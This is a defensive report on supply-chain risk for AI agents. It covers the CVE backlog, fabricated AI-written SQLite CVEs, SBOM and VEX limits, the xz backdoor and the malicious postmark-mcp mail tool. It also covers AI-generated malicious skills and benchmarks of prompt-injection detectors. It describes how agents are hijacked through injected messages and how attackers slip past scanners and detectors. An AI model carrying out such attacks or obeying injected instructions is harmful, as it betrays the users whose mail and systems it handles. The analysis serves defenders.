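The CVE catalogue is growing too fast for its maintainers to keep up. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it had gained more than 67,000 records in 2026 by 18 September, and that one forecast put the year's total at 96,000. The total had passed that forecast by 14 November, when the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 records for the year, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, and VulnCheck counted slightly more (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

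NIST, which runs the NVD, once aimed to analyse every record. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. At that pace it would analyse only about two-fifths of the records published by mid-November 2026.

In April 2026 NIST therefore began to enrich only the records that meet its priority criteria. The others still appear in the NVD, labelled "lowest priority" and with no analysis scheduled. NIST moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when a CNA has supplied one. It acknowledges that its criteria may miss some flaws with a serious impact, and users can request an analysis by email.

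A company that uses an obscure document converter could easily be affected by this. If few others use the converter, NIST may never analyse a flaw in it unless attackers exploit the flaw and CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue, whose entries NIST has always put first. This may do little harm if the CNA has already listed the affected versions correctly, but CNAs do not always do so. Kroah-Hartman counted 1,308 records from the first half of 2026 that gave the vendor as "n/a", more than the number of records for Microsoft. A scanner has difficulty matching such a record to the company's software.

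It can also be hard to get an identifier for a flaw in an agent add-on. Daniel Larson of CISA described the strain on CNAs of last resort at a July 2026 forum on AI and vulnerability discovery (CVE Program, 2026). AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects and in components that no CNA clearly covers, often with incomplete technical information. The CNA may need the software's maker to confirm a flaw, but an overloaded maker may not answer in time. A flaw in an MCP server that one person wrote and then stopped maintaining could go without an identifier for these reasons.

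Participants in the forum also reported delays in issuing identifiers. Some had seen incoming reports rise tenfold or more, while others reported little change. They had chosen to attend an event about this problem, so their experience may be worse than average, but the complaints about backlogs match what NIST says about its own work.

### Records of flaws that do not exist

In late July 2026, a batch of invented flaws got into the catalogue, many of them attributed to SQLite, a small database engine that many programs include, quite possibly the assistant's own harness. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog checked six of the SQLite records. They compared each record with the source code of the version it named, then ran the attack it described against a copy of SQLite set up to detect memory errors. None of the attacks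 worked. One record placed the flaw in a function that did not exist in the named version, and another cited line 3,555 of a file with only 2,706 lines.

All six came from a recently created GitHub collection of 55 advisories. JFrog concluded that 54 of them were fabricated and probably written by AI. The other described a real bug. Only some of the advisories had become published CVE records by the time MITRE rejected the batch on 31 July.

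Several safeguards failed before that. According to Berger, the NVD and CISA's enrichment service both rated the SQLite flaws as critical. Red Hat, a major Linux company, gave one of them the maximum severity score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6, which still counts as high. Nobody in this chain had to reproduce a bug before publishing or scoring it.

Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE did not contact the project's developers before it published the records. The current rules say that a CNA should make an effort to notify a product's supplier, but a CNA of last resort may skip this when resources are short and the supplier is not a CNA. SQLite's developers could become a CNA and get the first decision on such reports, but Hipp rejected the idea because he did not want to deal with more bureaucracy.

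Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, sees the episode as a reminder that MITRE and most other CNAs work on an "honor system" when they assign identifiers for other people's software. They often lack both the money and the equipment to check the reports they receive. If MITRE required a working demonstration of every flaw, it would probably have kept the SQLite reports out. But it would also lose some true reports, from people who can recognise a dangerous bug but cannot build an attack, and slow down the rest.

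Even if all 54 had become CVE records, they would have been about one in every 2,000 published in 2026 by mid-November. There may be more false records, because nobody has checked the rest of the catalogue in the same way. False records can also do damage out of proportion to their number. A company that repairs the most severe flaws first would have put the imaginary SQLite bugs near the top of its list. Berger also warns that an AI agent that repairs flaws automatically might search for a function that does not exist and make unnecessary changes to working code.

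### Replies and repairs

The catalogue's defenders say critics expect it to do a job it was never meant to do. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, since people need to know they mean the same flaw before they can discuss it, fix it or search for it. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable added that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but a particular company cannot tell from it whether to deal with that vulnerability first.

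This is a good defence of the catalogue, and it also supports the first premise of the argument against relying on records alone. A list of names cannot detect a new attack. Companies that treat a clean scan as evidence that their agent is safe need to understand this.

Gamblin also argued that the rising numbers are partly good news, because more organisations now look for flaws and report them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) likewise mentions that CNAs have been clearing old backlogs and that many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Some records may not describe vulnerabilities at all. The Linux kernel's developers, who had more records than any other vendor in the first half of 2026, assign identifiers freely because they hold that almost any bug might affect security. As jericho's *what do 2025 cve numbers mean* (2026) points out, they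 know that some of these bugs will have no effect on security.

Better bookkeeping does not explain all of the growth. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching for flaws with AI. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity records from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Many serious bugs that would once have stayed hidden are probably now getting records. This helps anyone who can install the fixes quickly, but nobody knows how many serious bugs remain hidden.

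Good records may also matter more than they did a year ago. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws during 2026 mainly to attackers quickly turning dangerous known flaws into attacks, rather than to many more new zero-days. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public announcements. If so, users have to patch a newly recorded flaw before attackers can exploit it, and those whose scanners must wait for missing product details start late.

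The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, one of several efforts to improve the records, sets conditions under which leading AI companies could assign identifiers to the flaws their models find. During the six-month trial, the companies would have to supply reproducible evidence and have a person check each finding. They could not assign an identifier for a product whose maker is already a CNA, and they would have to contact any other maker and wait 72 hours before assigning one. These conditions would probably have stopped the false SQLite records, but they bind only the companies in the pilot. The SQLite reports reached the catalogue through MITRE, which anyone can write to.

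On 22 September 2026, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE data. Mascellino lists possible measures, including the share of records that meet defined standards and how often records need correcting after publication. Either figure would help users judge how far to trust the catalogue. CISA has not set targets or deadlines for these measures.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked the public how it should modernise the NVD to cope with AI-powered research, with replies due by 13 October. CISA had already said in September 2025 that it wanted to share enrichment work among more organisations. That could reduce the backlog, but the SQLite case shows that more organisations can repeat the same mistake if none of them tests the flaw.

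These reforms would help most with the unknown flaw in the document converter, because users would get an accurate record sooner once somebody reported it. The rules would still allow a CNA to leave out the malicious update, so the reforms would do little about that.

Other databases already cover malicious packages. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, lists them under identifiers that begin with "MAL". Mondoo's *state of vulnerabilities 2026* (2026) counts 192,742 malicious packages in 2025, four times the number of CVE records. Almost three-quarters appeared in November, during an outbreak of a self-spreading program. About 50,000 appeared in the other eleven months, roughly as many as the year's CVE records. Mondoo sells security software and stresses that ordinary CVE scanners miss these packages, but a company can choose a scanner that reads both lists. Somebody still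 has to discover that a package is malicious before either list can include it, and the warning will help the company only if it knows that its assistant uses that package.

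## What a software bill of materials can reveal

An SBOM gives a company a list to check when it hears that a package is flawed or malicious, and a scanner can check it automatically. This works fairly well for recorded flaws in ordinary software, although a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It works much less well for an agent's add-ons, some of which are never listed.

### An SBOM for the mail tool

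CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, released on 29 July 2026 with partners in 13 other countries, sets out the fields an SBOM should have. The table fills in some of them for the assistant's mail tool, using details of the real postmark-mcp package. The library example-http is imaginary.

| Field | Mail tool | Library inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | postmark-mcp | example-http |
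| Version | 1.0.16 | 2.3.1 |
| Package identifier | pkg:npm/postmark-mcp@1.0.16 | pkg:npm/example-http@2.3.1 |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of the package file | SHA-256 value of the package file |
| Producer | phanpak | Example Project |
| Relationship | Includes example-http | Included in postmark-mcp |

The package identifier, or purl, combines the registry, name and version, so software can generate it automatically. The hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The producer field replaces an older "supplier" field, which people had used inconsistently for developers and distributors. Here it would contain phanpak, the name The Hacker News (2025) gives for the package's developer. A careful reader of the SBOM might have wondered why that name was not Postmark's.

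CISA now asks for every component, including components of components, rather than only the top-level ones requested in 2021. It also asks for a new software bill of materials for every release. If the list is complete, a company that hears of a flaw in a library can conclude that it is unaffected if the library isn't listed.

Complete lists are hard to produce, partly because the programs that generate them disagree about what a component is. In tests for *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), one popular generator, Trivy, listed a project's lock file as an application. A lock file records the exact version of every library a package manager installed. Almost all the generators also listed the programming language Rust as a component of at least one project.

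Lock files are a good source for SBOMs. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran two generators, Trivy and Syft, on the lock files of 2,414 open-source projects. The two produced identical lists of names and versions, which were 100% accurate when measured against those same lock files. This shows that the generators copy lock files faithfully, but a library that a developer had pasted into the code by hand would be missing from both the lock file and the SBOM.

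### How a scanner finds a match

*A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) describes how scanners use a software bill of materials. The scanner looks up each component's identifier in one or more vulnerability databases. If it finds a record for that package, it checks whether the installed version is among the affected versions and, if so, reports a match.

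Suppose a database lists a flaw in example-http that was introduced in version 2.0.0 and fixed in 2.3.4. The mail tool contains 2.3.1, which is in that range, so the scanner reports the flaw. Scanners match malicious packages the same way, but the entries for these packages usually list no fixed version. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the entry for postmark-mcp in an open database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, gives 1.0.16 as the first affected version and no end to the range. A scanner that uses this entry ignores version 1.0.15 and reports 1.0.16 and all later versions.

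Even comparing versions can go wrong. A scanner that compared version numbers as plain text would place 1.0.9 after 1.0.16, because the character 9 comes after 1, and would report a clean version as malicious. The purl standard does not define how to compare versions, so each scanner's developers have to choose a method.

### Silent misses

A scanner that finds no record reports nothing. It may also report nothing if it failed to look up the component, and the user often cannot tell which happened.

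The simplest cause is a wrong name. If the SBOM listed the mail tool as "postmark_mcp", the lookup would find no record, and the scanner would treat the tool like any package without known problems. Developers also copy libraries and publish them under new names. Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* that popular scanners do not identify such copies consistently, so a scanner may report a flaw in the original but miss it in the copy.

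Sometimes an SBOM names a component correctly, but nothing links that name to the vulnerability record. The NVD identifies products by CPE, an older naming scheme whose official names people choose by hand, while most modern tools prefer purls. Rosso and colleagues gave seven scanners an SBOM that identified a vulnerable component only by its CPE name. One scanner, Dependency-Track, reported the flaw. Another warned that it had skipped the component, and the remaining five gave no usable warning. Three of those five showed the component in their interface or output, so a user would reasonably have assumed that the scanner had checked it. The reverse problem arises when a CVE record lacks usable product details, as many now do because NIST no longer adds them to every record.

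Two scanners, Grype and dep-scan, ignored the version inside the purl and found the flaw only if a separate, optional field repeated it. Rosso and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all seven tools, and some have since released updates, so these results should not be used to choose a scanner. A company can still use the method to test its own scanner, by giving it an SBOM containing a component with a well-known flaw and checking whether the flaw appears in the report.

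Finally, the record may not exist. Better naming and better scanners can fix the other problems, but they cannot fix this one.

### False alarms and VEX statements

Scanners also report many flaws that pose no danger. Suppose the flaw in example-http is in a function that unpacks compressed files, and the mail tool never calls that function. The scanner still reports the flaw because the version matches, but an attacker cannot reach the faulty code through the mail tool.

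Zhou and colleagues checked how common false alarms are by inspecting the source code of 16 projects. They confirmed only nine of the 113 flaws that scanners had reported, so 92% of the alerts were false, mainly because of unreachable code. An analysis of which functions call which others removed 61.9% of the false alarms, but those left would still have outnumbered the real flaws. Sixteen projects is a small sample, but staff will soon ignore a scanner that is wrong nine times out of ten.

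A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement is meant to deal with this. It names a product, a recorded flaw and a status, such as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". The mail tool's producer could state that the tool is not affected by the flaw in example-http because it never calls the faulty function. A scanner that reads the statement can drop the alert.

Most of the scanners that Rosso and colleagues tested did not read VEX statements. When the researchers attached one that should have suppressed an alert, only Dependency-Track suppressed it, and only after the user manually triggered an extra step. Zhou and colleagues point out the deeper limitation that VEX provides a format for stating a conclusion but no way to establish it. Somebody at the producer still has to study the code, and the customer has to trust that person, which would be unwise if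 the producer were phanpak.

"Not affected" is harder to establish for agents than for ordinary software. If the assistant can write and run its own code, an attacker might use prompt injection to make it call the function that the mail tool never uses. A correct VEX statement about the mail tool could therefore still mislead readers about the machine as a whole.

### The xz backdoor

Companies with a perfect SBOM could still have installed the backdoored versions of xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund reported that somebody had hidden a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which probably let an attacker break into a machine through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that he had noticed logins using too much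 processing power. On his machine, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

An SBOM for a machine running the backdoored xz Utils would have listed the right name, version and producer. The hash would have matched too, because the malicious code was in the official release. Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, thought that the person who had submitted the code was either directly involved or had suffered a severe compromise, and he considered the second explanation less likely. Red Hat assigned CVE-2024-3094 only after his discovery. From then on, any company with a good SBOM could search it for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and find out within minutes whether it was affected.

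However, an SBOM for the SSH server would not necessarily have listed xz. The server does not use xz itself, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it to work with another system component that depends on xz. An SBOM generated from the server's original source code would therefore have omitted xz, while one for the finished Debian system should have included it.

### The postmark-mcp package

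The malicious mail tool follows the same pattern, with a shorter delay. OSV published its entry on 26 September 2025, nine days after the malicious release. Until then, a company could have listed the package correctly and run a working scanner every day without getting a warning. A scanner that relied only on CVE would have given no warning even after the OSV entry appeared, because the package had no CVE identifier.

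The phrase "no vulnerabilities" can be misleading because a package without known vulnerabilities can still be malware. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security company's report on the package, lists "No known vulnerabilities detected" beside a finding of malware for a later version, 1.0.18. Both results are correct because the package stole mail by design but had no recorded programming mistake that an outsider could exploit.

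The SBOM would have become useful on 26 September. Koi noted that the impostor deleted the package from npm, but the copies on users' machines kept running and sending mail to the attacker. Companies had to find those copies themselves. Koi also noted that developers often install MCP servers on their own, outside any inventory, so the companies that most needed an SBOM may not have had one.

Accurate identifiers are especially important because there are so many impostor packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package named mcp-server-postgres that imitated an official MCP server for the Postgres database. The impostor lacked the publisher's prefix that the official package carries, a difference that is easy to overlook in a name but shows up in a purl. The fake package ran its code during installation and sent out the machine's name, so checking an SBOM afterwards would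 not have prevented this.

### Add-ons that never reach the list

An SBOM is usually generated when software is built or released, but an agent may pick up new parts later. In *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (2026), Badlani and Bansal, two security specialists at software companies, point out that agents load skills and MCP servers while they run, depending on the task, and that most existing supply-chain tools do not detect this. If the assistant installs a skill for price quotations on a Tuesday, Monday's SBOM will not include it.

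A company could update the list each time the assistant loads something, but a hash covers only the files the company has. Badlani and Bansal describe a June 2026 test in which a security firm published a harmless fake skill that fetched part of its content from an outside link. The skill reportedly reached about 26,000 agents. After scanners had approved it, the firm could change the linked content without changing the skill's own files or their hash.

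Remote MCP servers pose a similar problem. If the mail tool ran on its provider's computers, the company would have only a web address and perhaps a credential. The provider, or someone who had broken into its systems, could replace the program without changing anything on the company's side. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes too often for the usual SBOM model to work well, and suggests that providers could supply snapshots on request. A snapshot would help a company investigate a known flaw, but the company would have to trust the provider to be honest.

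The malicious message is not a component of any kind. No SBOM could list an email that the assistant has not yet received.

### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials also lists the parts that distinguish an AI system from other software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published seven groups of minimum elements for one. For each model, these include its name, version, producer, hash and the earlier model it came from. For each dataset, they include its origin and how it was collected and labelled. Other elements cover the tools the system uses, how data moves between its parts and outside services, and its protections, such as controls against prompt injection.

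If researchers discovered that someone had corrupted a dataset, the assistant's owner could use the software bill of materials to find out whether its model was trained on it. The owner could also use the model file's hash to check whether someone had replaced the file. But many companies use a model over the internet and never possess the file, in which case they should mark the hash as unknown, according to the guidelines.

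The G7 list has no separate element for prompts or skills, though a company could add them under the system's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered but left out an element for how much an AI system decides on its own, which would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do. The elements are voluntary, and the group stresses that the list improves security only if companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. In its announcement of the list, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says it expects the list to change as AI develops.

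### Adding run-time data

*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a study in the University of Oxford's online archive, proposes combining an AI bill of materials with run-time records of the agent's network connections, tool calls and privileges. The system counts a recorded flaw as exploitable only if a listed component has it and the run-time data meet every condition an attack would need. If an attack needs an outgoing network connection and the agent has made none, the system marks the flaw "not affected" and records that in a VEX statement.

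The researchers tested this on about 10,000 component entries, arranged into synthetic agent workloads of 50 to 5,000 components. About 62% of the entries came from real software and the rest were artificial. The researchers measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of exploitable flaws found) and has a maximum of 1. The new method scored 0.93, compared with 0.78 for ordinary matching of components to CVE records, and it cut false positives by up to 42%. The extra information changed the verdict in 31% of cases involving AI-specific items such as models, prompts and tools.

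These figures need careful reading because Radanliev and colleagues had no independent list of which flaws attackers could really exploit. They used their own rules to decide the right answers, then scored a trained model on how closely it matched those answers. They are open about this and present the results as a test of consistency under controlled conditions. The 0.93 shows that the model learned the rules well, but someone would need to attempt the attacks to find out whether the rules are right.

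Their treatment of missing data is also questionable. When run-time records are incomplete, the rules lean towards "not affected", which the researchers call conservative. This limits the number of alarms, but a lost log file could make a dangerous flaw look harmless to a defender. An agent that has made no outgoing connections so far might also make one later in response to a malicious message.

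Every case in the test began with one of 3,842 CVE records, so the score does not measure how the method handles attacks without a record. The method could score a perfect 1.0 and still have missed the mail tool on 17 September. VEX has the same limit because it cannot describe a flaw that has no identifier.

### Finding affected systems quickly

The best argument for SBOMs is that they can help companies find affected software in the hours after someone publishes a flaw. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that developers had built into a huge number of Java programs, often through several layers of other libraries. When the flaw became public in December 2021, companies first had to find out where they had Log4j. A company with complete SBOMs could have searched them, while others had to ask suppliers or examine their programs one at a time. CISA says that SBOMs make responses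 significantly faster, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements.

Security staff had to find Log4j on their systems and then establish whether attackers could exploit it there. According to Radanliev and colleagues, this second step took a vast amount of time, and in many cases Log4j was not exploitable. Good VEX statements would have saved much of that time. Saving it matters more as attackers get faster at turning published flaws into attacks.

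### Pinned versions and proof of origin

The company can use the hashes in an SBOM even without a record of an attack. It can pin the mail tool, which means telling the package manager to install only version 1.0.15 with a particular hash. When the impostor releases 1.0.16, the package manager leaves the old version in place. If someone replaces the file for 1.0.15, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. Help Net Security reports that Noma recommends pinning MCP servers for this reason.

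Pinning would have stopped the malicious update from arriving automatically, but somebody eventually has to decide whether to accept a new version. If that person reads the code, one added line that copies all mail to a strange address is easy to spot. If not, waiting can help. A company that waited ten days before installing any routine release would have seen the warning about postmark-mcp first. Pinning also delays fixes, so the company would need to let urgent security fixes through sooner. A company that first installed the tool on 20 September would have pinned the malicious version.

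Provenance checks instead establish who made a package and how. A simple check would have worked for postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so anyone who looked for the package in its official documentation would not have found it. Provenance checks could also have helped with xz. The script that started the backdoor was in the release files people downloaded but not in the project's public source code. Freund found the difference after the fact. Checking that the release matched the source could have exposed the script earlier, although the rest of the malicious code was in the public source, disguised as test files.

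More formal systems attach a signed statement to each package identifying the source code and build service that produced it. These statements can prove where a package came from, but an attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of web development packages, showed that a package with a valid statement can still be malicious. Badlani and Bansal report that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. The attackers stole no passwords. They exploited weaknesses in the project's automated build process, so the real build system produced the malicious versions, and the signing service "correctly attested the build", in Badlani and Bansal's words, and issued valid statements for them.

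Provenance is still worth checking because it forces an attacker to break into a real project instead of copying its name. Agent add-ons often don't get even this check. Badlani and Bansal cite a test by the firm OX Security, which submitted a malicious sample to eleven MCP marketplaces, nine of which accepted it without review.

### Legal requirements

According to CISA and its partners, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but Rosso and colleagues write that the act does not strictly mandate SBOMs. CISA's account is probably more reliable, since the European Commission's digital department contributed to it. Customers may still have to ask for the SBOM, because buyers do not automatically receive the technical documentation.

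US federal policy became looser in 2026. On 23 January, the White House budget office withdrew two earlier memos on software security. Vought (2026) criticised them in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* for putting compliance ahead of real security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, but each can choose whether its contracts require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request. Vought advises agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud service to ask for one that covers the system as it actually runs. A few months later, Radanliev and colleagues still described SBOMs as compulsory for anyone who sells to the US government, which is no longer true as a general rule. CISA's July guidance creates no new requirements.

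These rules mainly affect established suppliers. The company might obtain a good SBOM for its document converter this way, but an impostor on npm has no reason to comply.

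## Recognising attacks by signature or trained detector

A company with a complete software bill of materials (SBOM) still depends on somebody else to discover that a component is malicious. Detectors examine files, messages or an agent's behaviour for signs of the attack itself. Some can catch attacks that nobody has recorded, but they also raise false alarms, and attackers can often test an attack against them in advance.

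### What each kind of detector has to know

A signature detector needs a record of the exact attack, or at least of a recognisable piece of it, such as the domain that received the stolen mail.

A classifier is a model trained on past attacks and harmless data. It scores each new email by how much it looks like an attack, and the software raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A general-purpose language model can do a similar job as a judge. It reads the user's request and the email, then answers whether the email tries to make the assistant do anything the user did not ask for. Both can catch attacks with new wording, as long as the attack resembles the classifier's training examples or is covered by the judge's question.

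Anomaly detection needs a model of normal behaviour instead. If the assistant normally writes only to customers, a contract sent to a stranger is unusual, whatever caused it. But an attacker may be able to train the detector to treat malicious activity as normal, as Axelsson points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Many products combine these methods. According to *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner for agent skills uses signatures and analysis of what the code would do, and can also use a language model.

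### How a signature reaches a defender

Somebody has to notice an attack before investigators can search the affected machines for details that would identify the same attack elsewhere, such as file hashes, network addresses or odd strings. Security staff call these indicators. Once the investigators publish them, other people turn them into rules that security software can run. A signature feed is a regularly updated supply of these rules, which a subscriber's software downloads and applies automatically.

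In February 2013, Mandiant published a report on a hacking group called APT1. The appendices listed the group's domain names and described the traces that more than 40 of its tools left. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post by the security analyst David Bianco, reports that a developer of the network-monitoring program Bro then wrote a module to search traffic for the domains. It also reports that Emerging Threats, which publishes detection rules, released signatures for many of the tools in the format used by Snort, another monitoring program.

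Bianco complained that most defenders concentrated on the domain names and neglected the more useful information about the tools. Part of the reason is that hashes and addresses are easy to obtain and load into security software, while information about attackers' methods is harder to identify and apply, according to Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*. DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet domains, says that analysts usually handle an indicator as a hash, address or domain with little context. If the assistant's owner found the mail thief's domain in a log, the feed might not show what the attacker had taken.

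Axelsson reviewed a large test of signature-based detectors that a university laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply when the testers used previously unknown attacks.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Bianco's pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers face once defenders learn to recognise each one. The table starts at the bottom, with the indicators attackers can change most easily, and applies each level to the malicious mail tool.

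| Indicator | Example | What the attacker has to do once defenders recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The hash of version 1.0.16 | Change any part of the file |
| IP address | The server that receives the stolen mail | Move to another server or use a proxy |
| Domain name | The domain that receives the stolen mail | Register and host another domain |
| Network or host artifact | A distinctive string in the copied messages | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
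| Tool | Code that all versions of the tool share | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Secretly copying outgoing mail | Learn a different way to attack |

This ranking depends on how much of a person's time each change takes, but AI can now write the tools. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 35 billion parameters, modified so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, write malicious skills. It produced 3,214 skills that passed their checks. When the model tried to plant malicious code, the attack worked 94.5% of the time in an isolated test environment. An attacker who can generate a new tool on demand loses little when defenders recognise the old one, so tools may now belong near the bottom of the pyramid. A domain name could take more work to replace than the tool that uses it, because somebody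 still has to register and host it.

Attackers can probably change their behaviour more easily now as well, though it is hard to tell by how much. The skills in the test all fell into 15 types of behaviour, such as stealing credentials or encrypting files for ransom. But Guo and colleagues fixed that list in advance and gave the model examples from real attacks, so the test cannot show whether a model would invent something new. The agents in the MONAI Label campaign moved between methods without a person having to learn any of them. Still, anyone stealing mail has to get it out somehow, and a defender who watches for that does not need to keep up with every new tool.

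### Why no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every computer virus without error. A virus, in his sense, is a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. The proof in Cohen (1984), *Cure of Computer Viruses*, takes four steps:

1. Suppose somebody has written a detector, D, that can examine any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
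2. Write a new program, CV, that runs D on CV itself and then does the opposite of what D's answer implies.
3. If D answers that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D answers that CV is not a virus, CV infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

D gives a wrong answer in both cases, so no such detector can exist. This diagonal argument also applies to other kinds of harm. If CV steals mail instead of infecting programs, the same steps show that no scanner can be right about every piece of code in every skill.

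Cohen's proof shows that any detector must either miss some viruses or raise some false alarms, but not that it must miss attacks. D has to be wrong about CV, but the error can be harmless: if D flags CV as a virus, it raises a false alarm about a program that does nothing. A detector that flagged every program would never miss a virus, though it would be useless.

Cohen also stressed that a defender can detect any particular virus. In his example, a virus marks infected files by putting 1234567 on the first line, so a defender can use that number as a signature and refuse to run any file that starts with it. The attacker can then change the number, and the defender can update the check. Cohen suggested that people might accept some false positives and false negatives to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise writes that "impossible doesn't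 mean hopeless", because a method can work well in practice without working in every case.

### False alarms among a million tool calls

Even a detector that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

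- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

Security staff would have to check about 1,010 alerts to find about 10 attacks. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all ten, only about 1% of alerts would point to real attacks. To raise that to half, false alerts would have to fall to 9.9 a day. This would require a false-positive rate of 9.9 ÷ 999,990, or roughly 1 in 100,000, which is a hundredth of the detector's actual rate.

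Axelsson reached the same figure for a small computer network in 2000. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. He wanted no more than about half of all alarms to be false, and thought even that might be too many. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost faith in the alarm by the time half its alerts were false.

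The problem is smaller where attacks make up a larger share of what the detector examines. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and Guo and colleagues give the total examined as 3,984. That is about 1.9%, compared with 0.001% of the tool calls. A scanner that caught 99% of those skills and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 75 true alerts and 39 false ones. Two-thirds of its alerts would be true, even though its false-positive rate is ten times as high as in the first example. The 1.9% is only a rough guide, since the researchers counted republished copies separately and did not have time to review every skill their tools flagged. But it suggests that checking skills before installing them will be easier for a company than checking every action afterwards.

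The company could also run a second, slower detector on the alerts from the first. If the second detector kept 99% of the true alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 10 true and 10 false alerts would remain. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, and two language models might easily misread the same email in the same way.

Exact signatures largely avoid the base-rate problem, because a match with the hash of a known malicious file is nearly always right. The problem matters most for classifiers, judges and anomaly detectors, the methods that might catch a new attack.

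### Prompt-injection detectors on agents' data

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection classifiers and two language-model judges on the kind of text an agent's tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two existing sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. The results contained no injections, so any alarm was a false positive. Liu then added injections and replayed the calls.

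At their standard settings, the classifiers flagged anything from none to over 90% of the harmless results. One of them, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. Another, ProtectAI v2, would have interrupted 69% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

Liu also adjusted each detector so that it flagged 1% of harmless text, then measured how many injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on BIPIA, an older test set of emails, tables and coding answers, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its makers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Where an instruction appeared seemed to matter more than whether PIGuard had seen its wording in training. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool results. It caught 52.1% of the results containing instructions it had seen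 and 55.8% of those containing instructions it had not. A company choosing a detector for its assistant should therefore test it on its own mail and documents, because a good score on a public test set may be a poor guide to how the detector will perform on them.

The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections and all of those in τ-bench. It raised no false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo results and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless τ-bench results. At a million harmless tool results a day, a 0.7% rate would mean 7,000 false alarms daily. The AgentDojo sample is also too small to establish a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector that wrongly flagged one result in 200 would still have a nearly one-in-five chance of raising no false alarms in 339 results.

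Liu used fixed attacks from public test sets and expects detection to be worse against an attacker who adapts to the detector. Liu recommends using detectors as a filter alongside defences that restrict what the agent can do.

### Attackers who adapt

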